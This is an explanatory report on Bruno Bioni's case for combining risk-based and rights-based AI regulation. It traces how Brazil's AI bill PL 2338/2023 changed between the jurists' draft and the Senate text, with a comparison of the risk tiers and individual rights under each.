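# Bruno Bioni's case for combining risk-based and rights-based AI regulation

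## Bruno Bioni and the making of Brazil's AI bill

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian data protection lawyer who argues that an AI law should scale the duties of companies and public bodies to the harm their systems could do. Bioni also argues that the law should give people affected by those systems enforceable rights, some of which should apply however low the risk. Bioni sat on the commission of jurists that drafted a bill along these lines, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill). The Brazilian Senate approved it in December 2024, and it has been before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, ever since.

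The argument depends on the difference between three ways of regulating AI. Risk-based regulation imposes heavier legal duties on systems that could do more harm in their context of use, so software for screening job applicants carries more duties than software for sorting holiday photographs. Bioni calls these rules "asymmetric" because their burden differs between systems and between the actors who build and use them. Rights-based regulation gives people affected by a system rights they can enforce against those who build or use it, such as a right to an explanation. Principles-based regulation states general aims, such as fairness or transparency, with few specific duties or enforceable rights.

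### A data protection lawyer

Bioni took a master's degree in civil law and a doctorate in commercial law at the University of São Paulo, and was a visiting researcher at the University of Ottawa. Bioni's book on data protection deals with the role and limits of consent, the rule that lets people decide what others may do with information about them. Later work turned to accountability, the principle that an organisation must be able to show how its use of data complies with the law. Bioni's later argument about AI, which combines rights for individuals with graded duties for organisations, seems to grow out of these two subjects.

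Bioni is also a founding director of Data Privacy Brasil, which combines a school and a non-profit research association. The school dates from 2018, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), a submission to Congress on the AI bill. Brazil also enacted its General Data Protection Law (LGPD, from its Portuguese initials) in 2018, which governs how companies, public bodies and individuals handle personal data.

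The LGPD gave Brazil a working example of combined risk-based and rights-based regulation before anyone drafted an AI bill on the same plan. In *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, Bioni, Garrote and Guedes (2023) class it as a cross-cutting law "with a risk-based and rights-based approach" and see a close resemblance to the techniques that legislators now propose for AI. The statute fits that description. People can access the data a company holds about them, have errors corrected, and request a review of fully automated decisions. Companies may have to report on the impact of their processing, and must notify the authority of security breaches that could cause significant risk or damage. An AI law that joined graded duties to individual rights would therefore extend a pattern that Brazilian firms and courts already know. This familiarity is a reason to think such a law is feasible in Brazil,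 but it does not show that the pattern suits AI as well as it suits databases.

### From PL 21/2020 to the jurists' draft

The first AI bill to advance in Brazil's Congress was PL 21/2020, which Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced. The Chamber approved it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure, in a version by Deputy Luísa Canziani that consisted mainly of general principles. Bioni and colleagues recount that, on a podcast that November, he criticized the deputies for relying on public hearings when they could also have opened a public consultation, which would have included people who had no voice at the hearings. A coalition of digital rights groups had already complained in September that AI "cannot be regulated at the drop of a hat".

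*The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector instead wanted a law that set out principles but no mechanisms for regulating risk. Rafael Zanatta and Mariana Rielli were Bioni's fellow directors at Data Privacy Brasil and were describing their opponents, but they describe a real disagreement over whether to have specific rules at all.

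On 17 February 2022, the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up an eighteen-member Commission of Jurists to write a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two Senate bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was in charge of the text as rapporteur. Bioni was one of several data protection specialists among the other members. Another was Danilo Doneda, who died before the commission's work was published. The commission dedicated the work to his memory.

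Over 240 days, the commission heard more than 90 people, held an international seminar in June 2022 and invited written contributions from anyone. Its report, the Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), is more than 900 pages long. Well over half of those pages are appendices recording the testimony and written contributions. The report also includes a survey of the authorities responsible for AI in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The draft law itself is short, with 45 articles and an explanatory memorandum dated 6 December 2022.

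In its memorandum, the commission said the draft aimed "to combine a risk-based approach with a rights-based regulatory model", as the English edition of *Key Themes* words it. The Portuguese verb is *conciliar*, which is closer to "reconcile" and suggests that the two might conflict. Bioni and colleagues write of a "difficult conciliation". The commission wanted the risk-based approach to provide governance tools that would reward companies for managing the dangers of their systems well and in good faith, and the rights-based model to provide obligations strong enough to let individuals, and society at large, examine what those systems do.

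The commission had in mind the person it called the most vulnerable link in the chain, someone whom AI already affects every day through the posts and advertisements a platform selects, a lender's decision on credit, or an official decision on eligibility for a public programme. It also wanted businesses to be able to predict how the law would be read, on the view that legal certainty helps innovation. From this it drew its best-known claim, that a country does not have to choose between protecting fundamental rights and developing its economy. The commission called this a premise, and its memorandum does not go on to demonstrate it. The memorandum draws comparisons with Brazil's consumer code and labour law, which face a similar tension, but does not estimate what compliance would cost or how it would affect investment.

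It is hard to say how much of this is Bioni's, because the memorandum went to the Senate in the name of the whole commission and attributes nothing to individual members except a closing remark by Doneda. It is good evidence of a position Bioni helped to form, but not of views that were his alone.

### Bioni's own defence of the bill

Pacheco introduced the draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. Data Privacy Brasil welcomed it in *Public note on the presentation of the Artificial Intelligence Bill*, which carried a statement by two of the organisation's directors, Zanatta and Bioni. Bioni said Brazil now had a proposal that "avoids the trap of false trade-offs", such as the idea that regulation would stifle innovation. Both directors praised the choice of strong legislation centred on rights, with stricter controls for high-risk uses. They placed the bill in a Brazilian tradition of protecting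 the weaker party that goes back to the Consumer Protection Code of 1990. They also commended its measures against discrimination, including indirect discrimination, where a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

Bioni's second argument in the note was that Brazil would be joining a global movement for concrete rules that included the European Union, the United States, Canada, UNESCO and the OECD. That was a fair reading of 2023, but it is now dated. *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026), from the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set AI regulation aside when they met in late September 2026. The case for the bill's design does not depend on who else has adopted something similar, but the political case for passing it was easier to make when more governments and international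 bodies supported such rules.

*Key Themes in AI Regulation*, published later in 2023 in Portuguese and English, is the fullest statement of the position. Bioni wrote it with Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes, who was then a doctoral student working on law and AI. Garrote worked on the structure and method of the research as a whole. In May and June 2023 she also wrote parts of the text, especially the part on risk-based regulation, which is central to the argument. All three share credit for the paper's claims, even those that match what Bioni had said elsewhere.

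Bioni and two colleagues compare PL 2338/2023 with other Brazilian bills and with rules and proposals from abroad, and conclude that it comes closest of the Brazilian texts to the international trend. One of the three had helped to draft the bill, but they still fault it for not expressly including collective rights, such as those to work and to a healthy environment, in its framework for assessing impacts. They also call it "rather reactive" because it lacks a chapter setting out a public programme and the institutions to run it, of the kind they find in the LGPD and in Brazil's internet law of 2014.

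### The bill in Congress

The Senate gave the bill to a temporary committee on AI, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. Zanatta and Rielli followed the negotiations closely. During 2024 Gomes replaced the plan for a single new authority with a system linking existing regulators, including those for telecommunications, health products and banking. In late November, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, he removed several protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs. Data Privacy Brasil publicly objected that senators were diluting the bill. But Gomes resisted later amendments that would have removed the sections on copyright and the remaining provisions on work.

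The committee approved the text unanimously on 5 December 2024. Despite their earlier complaints, Zanatta and Rielli urged the full Senate to pass it because it kept the core of the jurists' draft, in which duties rose with risk and some rights applied at every risk level. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 10 December. In this report, "the 2023 text" is the bill as Pacheco introduced it, which closely follows the jurists' draft. "The Senate text" is the December 2024 version, in which the articles are numbered differently.

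Progress in the Chamber has been much slower. In April 2025 its president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee of 33 deputies, plus one rotating seat, through the Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). Luísa Canziani, whose version of PL 21/2020 the Chamber had approved four years earlier, became chair, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, Ribeiro's opinion by 25 November, and a committee vote before the end of the year.

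Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted the speakers from the second hearing onwards and found that 33.1% came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. Counting people with several affiliations differently could change these shares, and they don't measure which speakers the deputies believed. The main topics included the balance between innovation and regulation, the protection of fundamental rights, and infrastructure and data centres.

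The vote did not follow. One complication was that only the executive may propose new administrative structures under the constitution. *Brazil's AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, explains that the government therefore sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 to create the national system for overseeing AI, with the data protection authority (ANPD) as coordinator. Motta and Ribeiro then agreed on a new timetable, with an opinion due on 19 May 2026 and a vote of the full Chamber on 27 May, but they missed both dates. *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a note by the law firm TozziniFreire, attributes the repeated delays to political deadlock, a lack of consensus on sensitive provisions and the election calendar.

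In early June Motta still hoped for a committee vote by the 9th and a vote of the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On the 9th he ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro had not finished the report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to the headline of O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). The Senate's position matters in practice because the bill must go back there if the Chamber changes it significantly. By mid-July Congress had postponed the bill until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported.

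The elections are over, but as of early December 2026 press coverage shows no Chamber vote on PL 2338/2023. On 1 October, Senado Notícias described the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. It was still there on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) discussed its rules on paying rights holders. At the start of December, the Chamber passed a different technology bill, which concerns competition and large platforms that favour their own products, as *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) explains. PL 2338/2023 is not law, and its tiers and rights could still change.

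While the bill, which was meant to go beyond principles, waits in the Chamber, other rules already apply to AI in Brazil. The LGPD covers AI systems that process personal data, and TozziniFreire lists several measures by sector regulators. The Federal Council of Medicine's rules, in force since August 2026, leave the final word on diagnosis and treatment with the physician and forbid AI systems to communicate diagnoses or treatment decisions directly to patients. The telecommunications agency, Anatel, has added eight AI principles to its general regulation, including fairness, transparency and non-discrimination, which operators must follow in all their work with AI.

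## What the risk tiers do and what the rights do

Principles like Anatel's give companies aims to pursue. PL 2338/2023 would add specific rights, and specific duties that increase with a system's risk tier. None of the rights depended on the tier in the 2023 text, but three do in the Senate text.

### How the 2023 text sorts systems

Article 13 of *Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) requires a provider to carry out a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before releasing it. A provider is anyone who develops a system to sell it or to use it in their own service. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk must keep a record of the assessment. The authority can overrule that decision and order an algorithmic impact assessment, a fuller study of the system's likely effects on people. Companies therefore classify their own systems, and the records they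 keep help only if the authority has the staff to check them.

At the top is excessive risk. Article 14 bans three kinds of system:

- those that use subliminal techniques to push people into harming their own health or safety
- those that exploit the weaknesses of specific groups, such as children or disabled people, to the same end
- those that public bodies use to give people a universal score for their behaviour or personality, and to decide on that basis who gets goods, services or public programmes

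The third ban applies only when the scoring is illegitimate or disproportionate, so officials could argue that a particular scheme is neither.

Article 15 covers police use of remote biometric identification, such as cameras that continuously match faces in a public place against a database. Police could use it only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. The case would also have to involve a crime with a maximum sentence above two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress. Bioni and colleagues call this a moratorium, since police would have to wait for Congress to pass that law.

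Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk uses. Ten are education, hiring and the management of workers, access to essential services, credit scoring, emergency dispatch, the courts, autonomous vehicles, health, biometric identification, and safety devices in critical infrastructure. Three concern crime: predicting who will offend, searching large datasets for patterns, and judging the credibility of evidence. The last is migration and border control. Several entries cover a whole field. The health entry, for example, includes diagnostic tools but is not limited to them, so read literally it could also cover software that books appointments.

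Under Article 18, the authority can add a use to either of the upper tiers if it meets at least one of nine criteria, which include the scale of use, harm that is hard to reverse, effects on a vulnerable group, and a record of damage by a similar system. Bioni and colleagues argue that criteria of this kind give companies legal certainty and keep the law up to date. The legal certainty is harder to see, because one criterion is that a system may negatively affect "the use of a service", which could describe almost any commercial software. The main limit on the authority is that it must consult the sector's regulator and the public and analyse the likely impact of the change before adding a use.

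Everything outside the two upper tiers falls into the residual category, which still carries duties. Article 19 requires the providers and operators of every system to:

- be open about their use of AI and how they govern it
- manage data so as to limit bias
- comply with data protection law
- organise their training and testing data properly
- keep the system secure

For high-risk systems, Article 20 adds technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, stronger measures against bias, and technical means of explaining results. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override or stop it, and must know that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily. The tier also affects compensation. Those responsible for a high-risk system are liable for harm without proof of fault, while for other systems the law presumes fault but lets them try to rebut it.

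### The six rights in the 2023 text

A person affected by a system has six rights. The right to **information** applies before the person contracts for or uses the system, and covers whether the interaction is automated, what the system does, who operates it, what role humans play, which categories of personal data it uses, and what its makers have done about accuracy and bias. The right to **explanation** applies afterwards and lets the person request the criteria and main factors behind a particular decision, recommendation or prediction. The explanation is free, and the company has fifteen days to provide it, a deadline it can extend once.

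**Contestation** is the right to challenge a result and have it reviewed, including when it depends on unsuitable data or unreliable statistics. **Human participation or review** lets the person ask for a human to step in. An operator that can prove this is impossible must find another effective way to re-examine the decision. If a decision could endanger life or would be hard to reverse, a human must make the final determination even if no one asks. The last two rights are **non-discrimination**, including the correction of biases, and **privacy**, including the protection of personal data.

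Bioni and colleagues point to the provision that "some rights apply regardless" of risk as a sign that the bill can reconcile its risk-based and rights-based approaches. The commission's memorandum, in Senado Federal's report, lists information and transparency as basic rights wherever a person deals with a machine. It adds contestation and human intervention where a system has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on someone. Under the bill's articles, the rights to non-discrimination, privacy and explanation have no threshold, so anyone affected by any system could ask for an explanation.

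Whether a person can contest a decision and seek its review depends on how it affected them. If a landlord used a system from the residual category to turn down a tenant, the tenant could still contest the result if it significantly affected their interests.

The duties leave a gap in support for the right to explanation. Every operator has to answer requests for explanation, but only the providers and operators of high-risk systems must build in technical means of explaining results. Article 19 covers part of the gap by requiring internal processes capable of meeting people's rights. A small firm that rents its software from a large one might still struggle to explain the software's results.

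The right to non-discrimination relies on two definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil adopted in 2022 with constitutional status. Direct discrimination is any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, based on personal characteristics such as race, gender, class, age or disability, whose purpose or effect is to deny people equal enjoyment of their rights. The words "or effect" mean that nobody has to prove intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion can disadvantage a particular group without a reasonable and legitimate justification. The second definition matters for AI because a model that never receives a person's race can still use a postcode that closely correlates with it.

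Article 12 also bans the use of systems that may lead to either kind of discrimination, whatever their risk tier. Bioni and colleagues see the two definitions as one way the bill responds to Brazil's structural inequalities instead of copying a foreign law.

### What the Senate changed

Only the Senate has approved this text, but it bears the name of Brazil's National Congress (2024) because Brazilian bills use the wording they would have as law. Four senators voted against it, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), though accounts of the vote often call it unanimous.

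Article 5 of the Senate text gives three of the six rights to people affected by any system, "regardless of its degree of risk", while Article 6 gives the other three only to people affected by a high-risk system.

| Right | 2023 text | Senate text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Every system, in advance and in detail | Every system except those used only for cybersecurity; less detail |
| Explanation | Every system, within 15 days, extendable once | High-risk systems only, within a "reasonable" period |
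| Contestation | Any system, if the effect is legal or significant | High-risk systems only |
| Human review | Any system, if the effect is legal or significant | High-risk systems only |
| Non-discrimination | Every system | Every system, with narrower definitions |
| Privacy and data protection | Every system | Every system |

Explanation is no longer a baseline right. Contestation and human review used to apply only to decisions with significant effects, and now they depend on the system's classification. Someone affected by a high-risk system no longer has to show that the effect was significant, but someone who suffers a serious effect from a system outside that tier loses both rights under this bill.

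This could happen with credit scoring, which was on the 2023 list of high-risk uses until the Senate took it off. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of more than 50 civil society groups, asks the Chamber to restore it because of the risk of unfair discrimination, in a briefing for deputies titled *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025). If a bank refuses someone because of a score, that person might argue that credit is an "essential" private service, which is still a high-risk area. If that argument failed, they would have no right to an explanation under the bill. They could still request a review under the LGPD if the decision was fully automated, because the bill's Article 5 preserves the rights in that law.

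More now depends on how a system is classified, but the Senate made classification less reliable by making the preliminary assessment, which the 2023 text required, optional for companies. Under the Senate text, the assessment is good practice, and companies that do it get benefits such as priority when a system needs a conformity check. Regulators can still ask for an assessment or reclassify a system, but a company that never assessed its system may have no record for an affected person to dispute. The coalition wants the assessment to be compulsory again, with a simplified version or an exemption for small firms and startups.

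The three remaining baseline rights are also weaker. A general right to know about one's interactions with AI, including whether they are automated, has replaced the detailed list of advance information. The definition of indirect discrimination used to exempt practices with a good justification, but now it covers only practices that are already "abusive or unlawful". This probably makes claims harder, because showing that a neutral rule disadvantages a group would no longer be enough to require a justification. The baseline now mostly lets people know that they are dealing with AI and keeps protections they largely have under other laws, without giving them a general way to question a decision.

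The Senate also replaced Article 19's list of duties for all systems with a general obligation to keep systems secure and respect people's rights, leaving the details to regulation. For high-risk systems, it divided duties more clearly between developers and the organisations that use the systems. Developers must test the system and record how they governed its development, while the organisations using it must document its operation and human supervision.

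The high-risk list fell from fourteen uses to twelve, and many entries gained qualifiers. Health tools, for example, count only where there is a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity. A system that performs a narrow procedural task, or does not influence the result, is not high-risk. This exemption deals with the problem of appointment software, but it gives companies more grounds to dispute whether their systems are high-risk.

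The Senate strengthened the bans, which now cover developing a prohibited system as well as using one. It also banned autonomous weapons, tools meant to produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that judge from someone's traits or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime, which were classed only as high-risk in 2023. The coalition objects that several bans depend on a system's purpose, which is difficult to prove. A tool that can generate abuse material might escape the ban if nobody built it for that purpose.

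In its 2025 submission, Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, proposed two new baseline rights, one to object to the use of one's personal data in training AI and one to be free from abusive manipulation by AI systems. It also proposed a right to take part in assessing the impact of high-risk systems. Its redraft of Article 6 still limits the rights to explanation, contestation and human review to high-risk systems. The organisation was trying to widen the baseline without restoring what the Senate had removed.

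The Chamber has not yet offered an alternative: press coverage up to early December 2026 shows no published text from Ribeiro.

### Live face recognition by police

Under the 2023 text, police could not connect street cameras to a database of wanted people until Congress passed the separate federal law. Even then, the system would be high-risk, because biometric identification is on the list. The police would need to consult the public in advance, complete an algorithmic impact assessment, and stop using the system if they could not substantially reduce the risks. An officer would have to review any match before acting on it. The person identified could ask for an explanation, contest the match and demand human review.

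The Senate text bans anyone, including private companies, from using real-time identification in public places, with four exceptions. Two resemble the old conditions and cover searches for victims and missing people, and crimes in progress. The other two let police use it to investigate suspects, with a judge's prior authorisation, and to recapture fugitives or enforce warrants and other court orders. None of the four requires a separate federal law. The coalition says these exceptions would legalise much of what police already do.

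It also complains that the text gives the permitted uses neither a risk level nor governance rules. The complaint about governance rules goes too far, because public bodies must complete an impact assessment before using biometric identification, and an official must review the system's inference. But the complaint about the risk level is right, and the omission affects people's rights. General biometric identification is no longer on the high-risk list, so it is unclear whether someone the cameras misidentify could demand an explanation or contest the match under Article 6. Their baseline rights would apply, but the Senate text does not require the official's review to come before any action against them. The coalition cites a press report of a man whom police wrongly detained at a stadium after a face recognition error, and a review after the arrest would not have prevented his detention.

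### A filter for job applications

An employer uses software to rank applicants and interviews only the top fifty. Both texts list this as high-risk. Under the 2023 text, the provider must assess and test the software. Both the provider and the employer must document and log its operation, control for bias and complete an impact assessment. An applicant can find out in advance that software will rank them. If rejected, they can ask for the main factors within fifteen days, correct wrong data, contest the ranking and request human review. If the software favoured people who live near the office and so disadvantaged those from poorer districts, the employer would need a legitimate justification.

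Most of this remains in the Senate text, and the applicant does not have to prove that the rejection had a significant effect. However, the applicant may wait longer for an explanation, and a claim of indirect discrimination would have to meet the narrower definition. Software that only converts CVs to a standard format would probably fall outside the high-risk tier, but software that decides who gets an interview clearly influences the result. Workers already in a job lose more, because the 2023 list expressly included systems that distribute tasks and the Senate list does not. This could matter to a delivery rider whose app assigns orders.

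### A shop's chatbot

A shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries and recommends products belongs in the residual category under both texts. The 2023 text still requires the chatbot's provider to assess the risk and keep a record, and the shop has the general duties that apply to every system. Customers can learn beforehand that they are dealing with a machine and what data it uses, and they can ask why it recommended a particular product. For a shop with thousands of customers and a rented chatbot, answering such requests could be a real burden with little benefit to anyone.

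The Senate text removes that burden by making the preliminary assessment voluntary, but the chatbot's output would have to include an identifier marking it as AI-generated, in a form that regulation would set. Customers keep their rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination.

The difference becomes serious if the shop also lets the chatbot decide on refunds. Suppose the chatbot refuses to refund a broken refrigerator that cost a customer a month's wages. Under the 2023 text, the customer could demand an explanation and, since the loss is arguably significant, contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it. Under the Senate text, the customer could do none of this unless regulators classified the chatbot as high-risk. Otherwise, the customer would have to rely on the Consumer Protection Code, or on the LGPD if the refusal was fully automated and used their personal data.

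## Why Bioni holds that a law needs both

The Senate made the refrigerator customer's right to challenge a refusal depend on how regulators classify the chatbot. To justify combining risk-based and rights-based regulation, Bioni has to explain why people should have any rights that don't depend on a system's risk tier.

*Key Themes* does not set the case out step by step, but four claims in it add up to an argument:

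- Risk depends on context, so duties should vary with it.
- Some rights are not negotiable, so they must hold whatever the risk.
- The public should help decide which risks are acceptable.
- Protecting rights steers innovation and need not obstruct it.

The order of these claims, and the step from them to the conclusion that a law needs both layers, are a reconstruction.

### Duties should follow context

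Bioni and colleagues treat risk as an aid to decisions, used to predict what might happen and choose how much of it to accept. Assessors usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. In a fuller version, which Bioni and colleagues take from the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, probability also includes how many people are exposed, and severity includes how hard the damage would be to undo.

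All of these depend on how the software is used. The same software could sort a shop's emails or a government's asylum claims, and a single set of duties would be too heavy for the shop or too light for the government. The authors say this explicitly.

General-purpose models are hard to regulate by risk because they have no single context of use. The same model can write poems, screen job applicants and summarise medical notes. Bioni and colleagues accept that generative AI "puts a strain on risk-based regulation", and their answer has two parts.

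The 2023 text widened what developers must assess beyond known and foreseeable risks to include those that one could reasonably expect from the system. Where harm might be irreversible, assessors also had to consider incomplete or even speculative evidence. This follows the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a danger does not excuse a failure to guard against it.

The other is to divide duties along the supply chain, because the developer knows how the model works and the business using it knows what the model is for. The authors cite a 2023 proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues for three layers of audit, covering the developer's internal governance, the model before release, and each product built on it.

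The 2023 text only partly implemented this plan. It required a full impact assessment only for high-risk systems, so a developer that listed only harmless purposes might never have had to consider unexpected ones. Bioni and colleagues contrast this with a 2023 European Parliament draft that gave developers of foundation models duties at every level of risk. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker objected that the draft would in practice treat all such models as high-risk and make them unworkable. Bioni and colleagues reply that assessing the models would be justified anyway because they already pose specific risks, including disinformation, discrimination, and damage to competition and the environment.

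That reply is reasonable, but it implies that context alone cannot determine the burden on developers. If a developer owes duties before anyone knows how a model will be used, those duties must also depend on the model's reach or capability.

The Senate text does more about the supply chain. A company preparing an impact assessment can ask others in the chain for the information it needs, subject to trade secrets. A company that discovers a serious unexpected risk to people's rights after release must tell the regulator and the rest of the chain. In 2025 the Chamber had still not settled whether to regulate foundation models or the systems built on them. Rodrigues, Nóvoa and Mendonça (2025) list this among the unresolved questions at the hearings in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, along with an analogy between engines and cars.

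### Some rights hold whatever the risk

Bioni and colleagues explain the bans by writing that "there are certain rights that are non-negotiable". They think the top tier helps reconcile the two approaches, because there the law uses a risk category to protect a right from being traded off. On police use of face recognition, for example, they cite studies showing that errors fall most heavily on already marginalised groups. Supporters of a ban think no benefit could outweigh that harm, while supporters of a moratorium think better technology or safeguards might eventually prevent it.

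Bans protect people only from the worst uses. The authors also approve of rights that apply at every tier, but the following argument that a law *must* have them is one possible reconstruction. A risk tier describes a type of system, and a type that is safe on the whole can still seriously harm one person. If software wrongly turns away one customer in ten thousand, a regulator may sensibly leave it in the residual category, but the customer still needs a way to object. Baseline rights also protect people when a company or regulator has put a system in the wrong tier.

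A right is worth little unless someone has a duty to honour it. Claudia Quelle, a scholar of European data protection law, describes risk under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a mandatory reference for calibrating the obligations of those who handle data. Bioni and colleagues cite this description in support of graded duties, but it also supports the objection that if duties shrink when risk is low, the matching rights may shrink with them. In the 2023 text, for example, the right to explanation has only weak support outside the high-risk tier.

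The authors reply that a risk-based approach "does not replace the principles and rules of data protection". Risk affects how much an organisation must do to comply, but it must still comply. Adjusting the effort to the risk works well for security, where a small mailing list needs less protection than a hospital's records and both can be adequately secure. It works less well for explanations, because a person either gets one or does not.

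The authors' definition of asymmetric regulation also makes the reply harder to sustain, because it lists "obligations, rights and responsibilities" together as things whose intensity varies with risk. They therefore accept that some rights will be stronger at higher tiers, and the dispute is over which rights may be dropped at lower ones. The Senate limited the rights to explanation, contestation and human review to high-risk systems. Legislators can cut rights from any kind of law, but here the high-risk tier gave senators a convenient way to restrict these rights while still describing the result as a combination of both approaches.

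Bioni and colleagues call reconciling the two approaches "difficult" and warn that general talk of asymmetric regulation must not empty rights and democratic oversight of substance. But some of the signs they propose for judging whether a law has succeeded would not have revealed what the Senate did. These signs are whether rights have their own chapter ahead of the risk tiers and how far the law goes in banning uses. The Senate text still puts rights first, and it bans more uses than the 2023 text did. A better test is what a person can demand from the operator of a system in the lowest tier.

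That test also helps assess Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag's more sceptical claim, made in 2025, that the language of rights can disguise risk management. The claim fits the 2023 text poorly, because a person could demand an explanation before anyone had classified the system. It fits the Senate text better, because people can contest a decision only once the system counts as high-risk.

The Brazilian jurist Ana Frazão has doubts about risk-based regulation itself. Such doubts count against the duties graded by risk. Under the Senate text, they also apply to the three rights that depend on the high-risk tier, since people would lose those rights if a system were wrongly classified, but they do not apply to the baseline rights.

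### The public should help decide which risks are acceptable

This claim has the clearest roots in Bioni's own work. In a 2022 book on accountability in data protection, Bioni wrote that what is at stake is how many different actors can use their powers to reduce an imbalance between them, in "a process of co-deliberation rather than informational domination". *Key Themes* applies the idea to AI with the help of the American law professor Margot Kaminski, who distinguishes four models of risk regulation:

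- **Quantitative regulation** grew out of American health, safety and environmental law between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials multiply the probability of a harm by its severity, compare the result with the benefits, and decide how much risk is acceptable. In the 1970s, for instance, the US Food and Drug Administration put a number on the acceptable risk from diethylstilbestrol, a carcinogen.
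- **Democratic oversight** has its main example in the US National Environmental Policy Act. Someone must assess a project's risks before it begins and publish the assessment so that the public can discuss it.
- **Allocation by risk** began in the United Kingdom and spread abroad in the 2000s. Regulators score companies and activities, then concentrate inspections where the scores are highest.
- **Enterprise risk management** leaves the work to companies, which look for risks from design through to use, largely to avoid liability and penalties.

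The models differ in who decides: officials with a formula, the public, a regulator with a limited number of inspectors, or the company itself.

Bioni and colleagues find all four models in the bill's 2023 text. In a comparison they call provisional, they rate it high on every model except allocation by risk, where they rate it average. The high rating for quantitative regulation seems generous because it rests on the bill's detailed tiers, which list high-risk uses without calculating their risk.

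They themselves prefer democratic oversight. Following Kaminski, they argue that the risks of AI are, to varying degrees, unknown, impossible to quantify and socially disputed. A formula is not much help when people disagree about what should count as harm.

They also argue that Brazil already has experience with this from environmental law. Environmental councils at federal, state and municipal level bring together public bodies, businesses and civil society, and have powers over environmental rules. Members of the public can speak at hearings on environmental impact studies, so people who live near a proposed highway can question it before construction begins.

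The precedent shows that public participation in technical decisions is feasible in Brazil, but it is less clear how well it would transfer to AI. A highway stays in one place and its neighbours know it affects them, whereas people rejected by a hiring system may never meet one another or learn that the system exists, and its developer may change it every month. To address some of these difficulties, the authors propose a public database of high-risk systems, repeated assessments throughout a system's life, and fresh participation whenever an assessment is renewed.

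#### How an impact assessment connects risk and rights

The main tool for this oversight is the algorithmic impact assessment. The 2023 text gave it four stages: preparation, identifying risks, reducing them, and monitoring any remaining risks. The assessment draws on both layers of the law, because the risk tier determines who must carry it out and people's rights determine what counts as damage. If the conclusions are public, someone affected by the system can use them to decide what to contest.

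Publishing the assessments is therefore essential, but the LGPD does not require it for the equivalent reports on personal data. Kaminski doubts that companies will reduce their risks if nobody outside sees the assessment. The 2023 text made the conclusions public, subject to trade secrets, so the published version could still leave out the details a rejected applicant most needs.

There is also disagreement about whether an assessment should cover benefits. Bioni and colleagues cite work by the Council of Europe's former committee on AI, which held that an assessment should look for possible human rights violations and leave the weighing of benefits to a later decision. Otherwise a company could use a system's benefits to justify a violation before anyone had examined it properly. Data Privacy Brasil's 2025 submission to the Chamber instead proposes a minimum method in which companies record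 a system's benefits alongside its risks. Recording benefits is not the same as trading rights against them, but the proposal separates the search for violations from the weighing of benefits less clearly than the committee did.

#### Where the bill falls short on participation

Bioni and colleagues think the bill does too little on participation. In their comparison of participation rules, they note that the 2023 text does not define who should take part and provides for participation only when a company updates its assessment. By then the system may already be in use, and objecting to it is harder.

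Their complaint about collective rights follows from the same concern. They mention poorly paid data labelers and illegal mining for the materials in chips. An individual right to an explanation does not help the people harmed in either case, because no AI system has made a decision about them.

Data Privacy Brasil tries to fill both gaps in its submission. The Senate text lets the authorities decide when public participation is necessary. The submission would make it compulsory in impact assessments, and only the central authority, working with the sector regulators, could simplify or waive it. Civil society organisations could exercise the proposed right of participation on behalf of affected people, and companies would have to invite vulnerable groups. The organisation draws on a 2025 study by Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, who argue that affected people hold rights and should not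 be treated as mere stakeholders.

The submission would also make the whole assessment public, except for trade secrets, whereas the Senate text would make only the conclusions public. It also proposes a right of access to environmental information about data centres, including their energy and water use. Companies could not withhold this information on grounds of trade secrecy.

These proposals would bring the two layers closer together by turning participation from a feature of risk management into a right people could claim. But that right would still cover only high-risk systems, so it would not help people affected by a system that a company had wrongly classified as lower risk.

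The submission reflects the organisation's current position more than Bioni's personal one. It is credited to the research team collectively, has no individual signatories, and lists Bioni as one of three directors.

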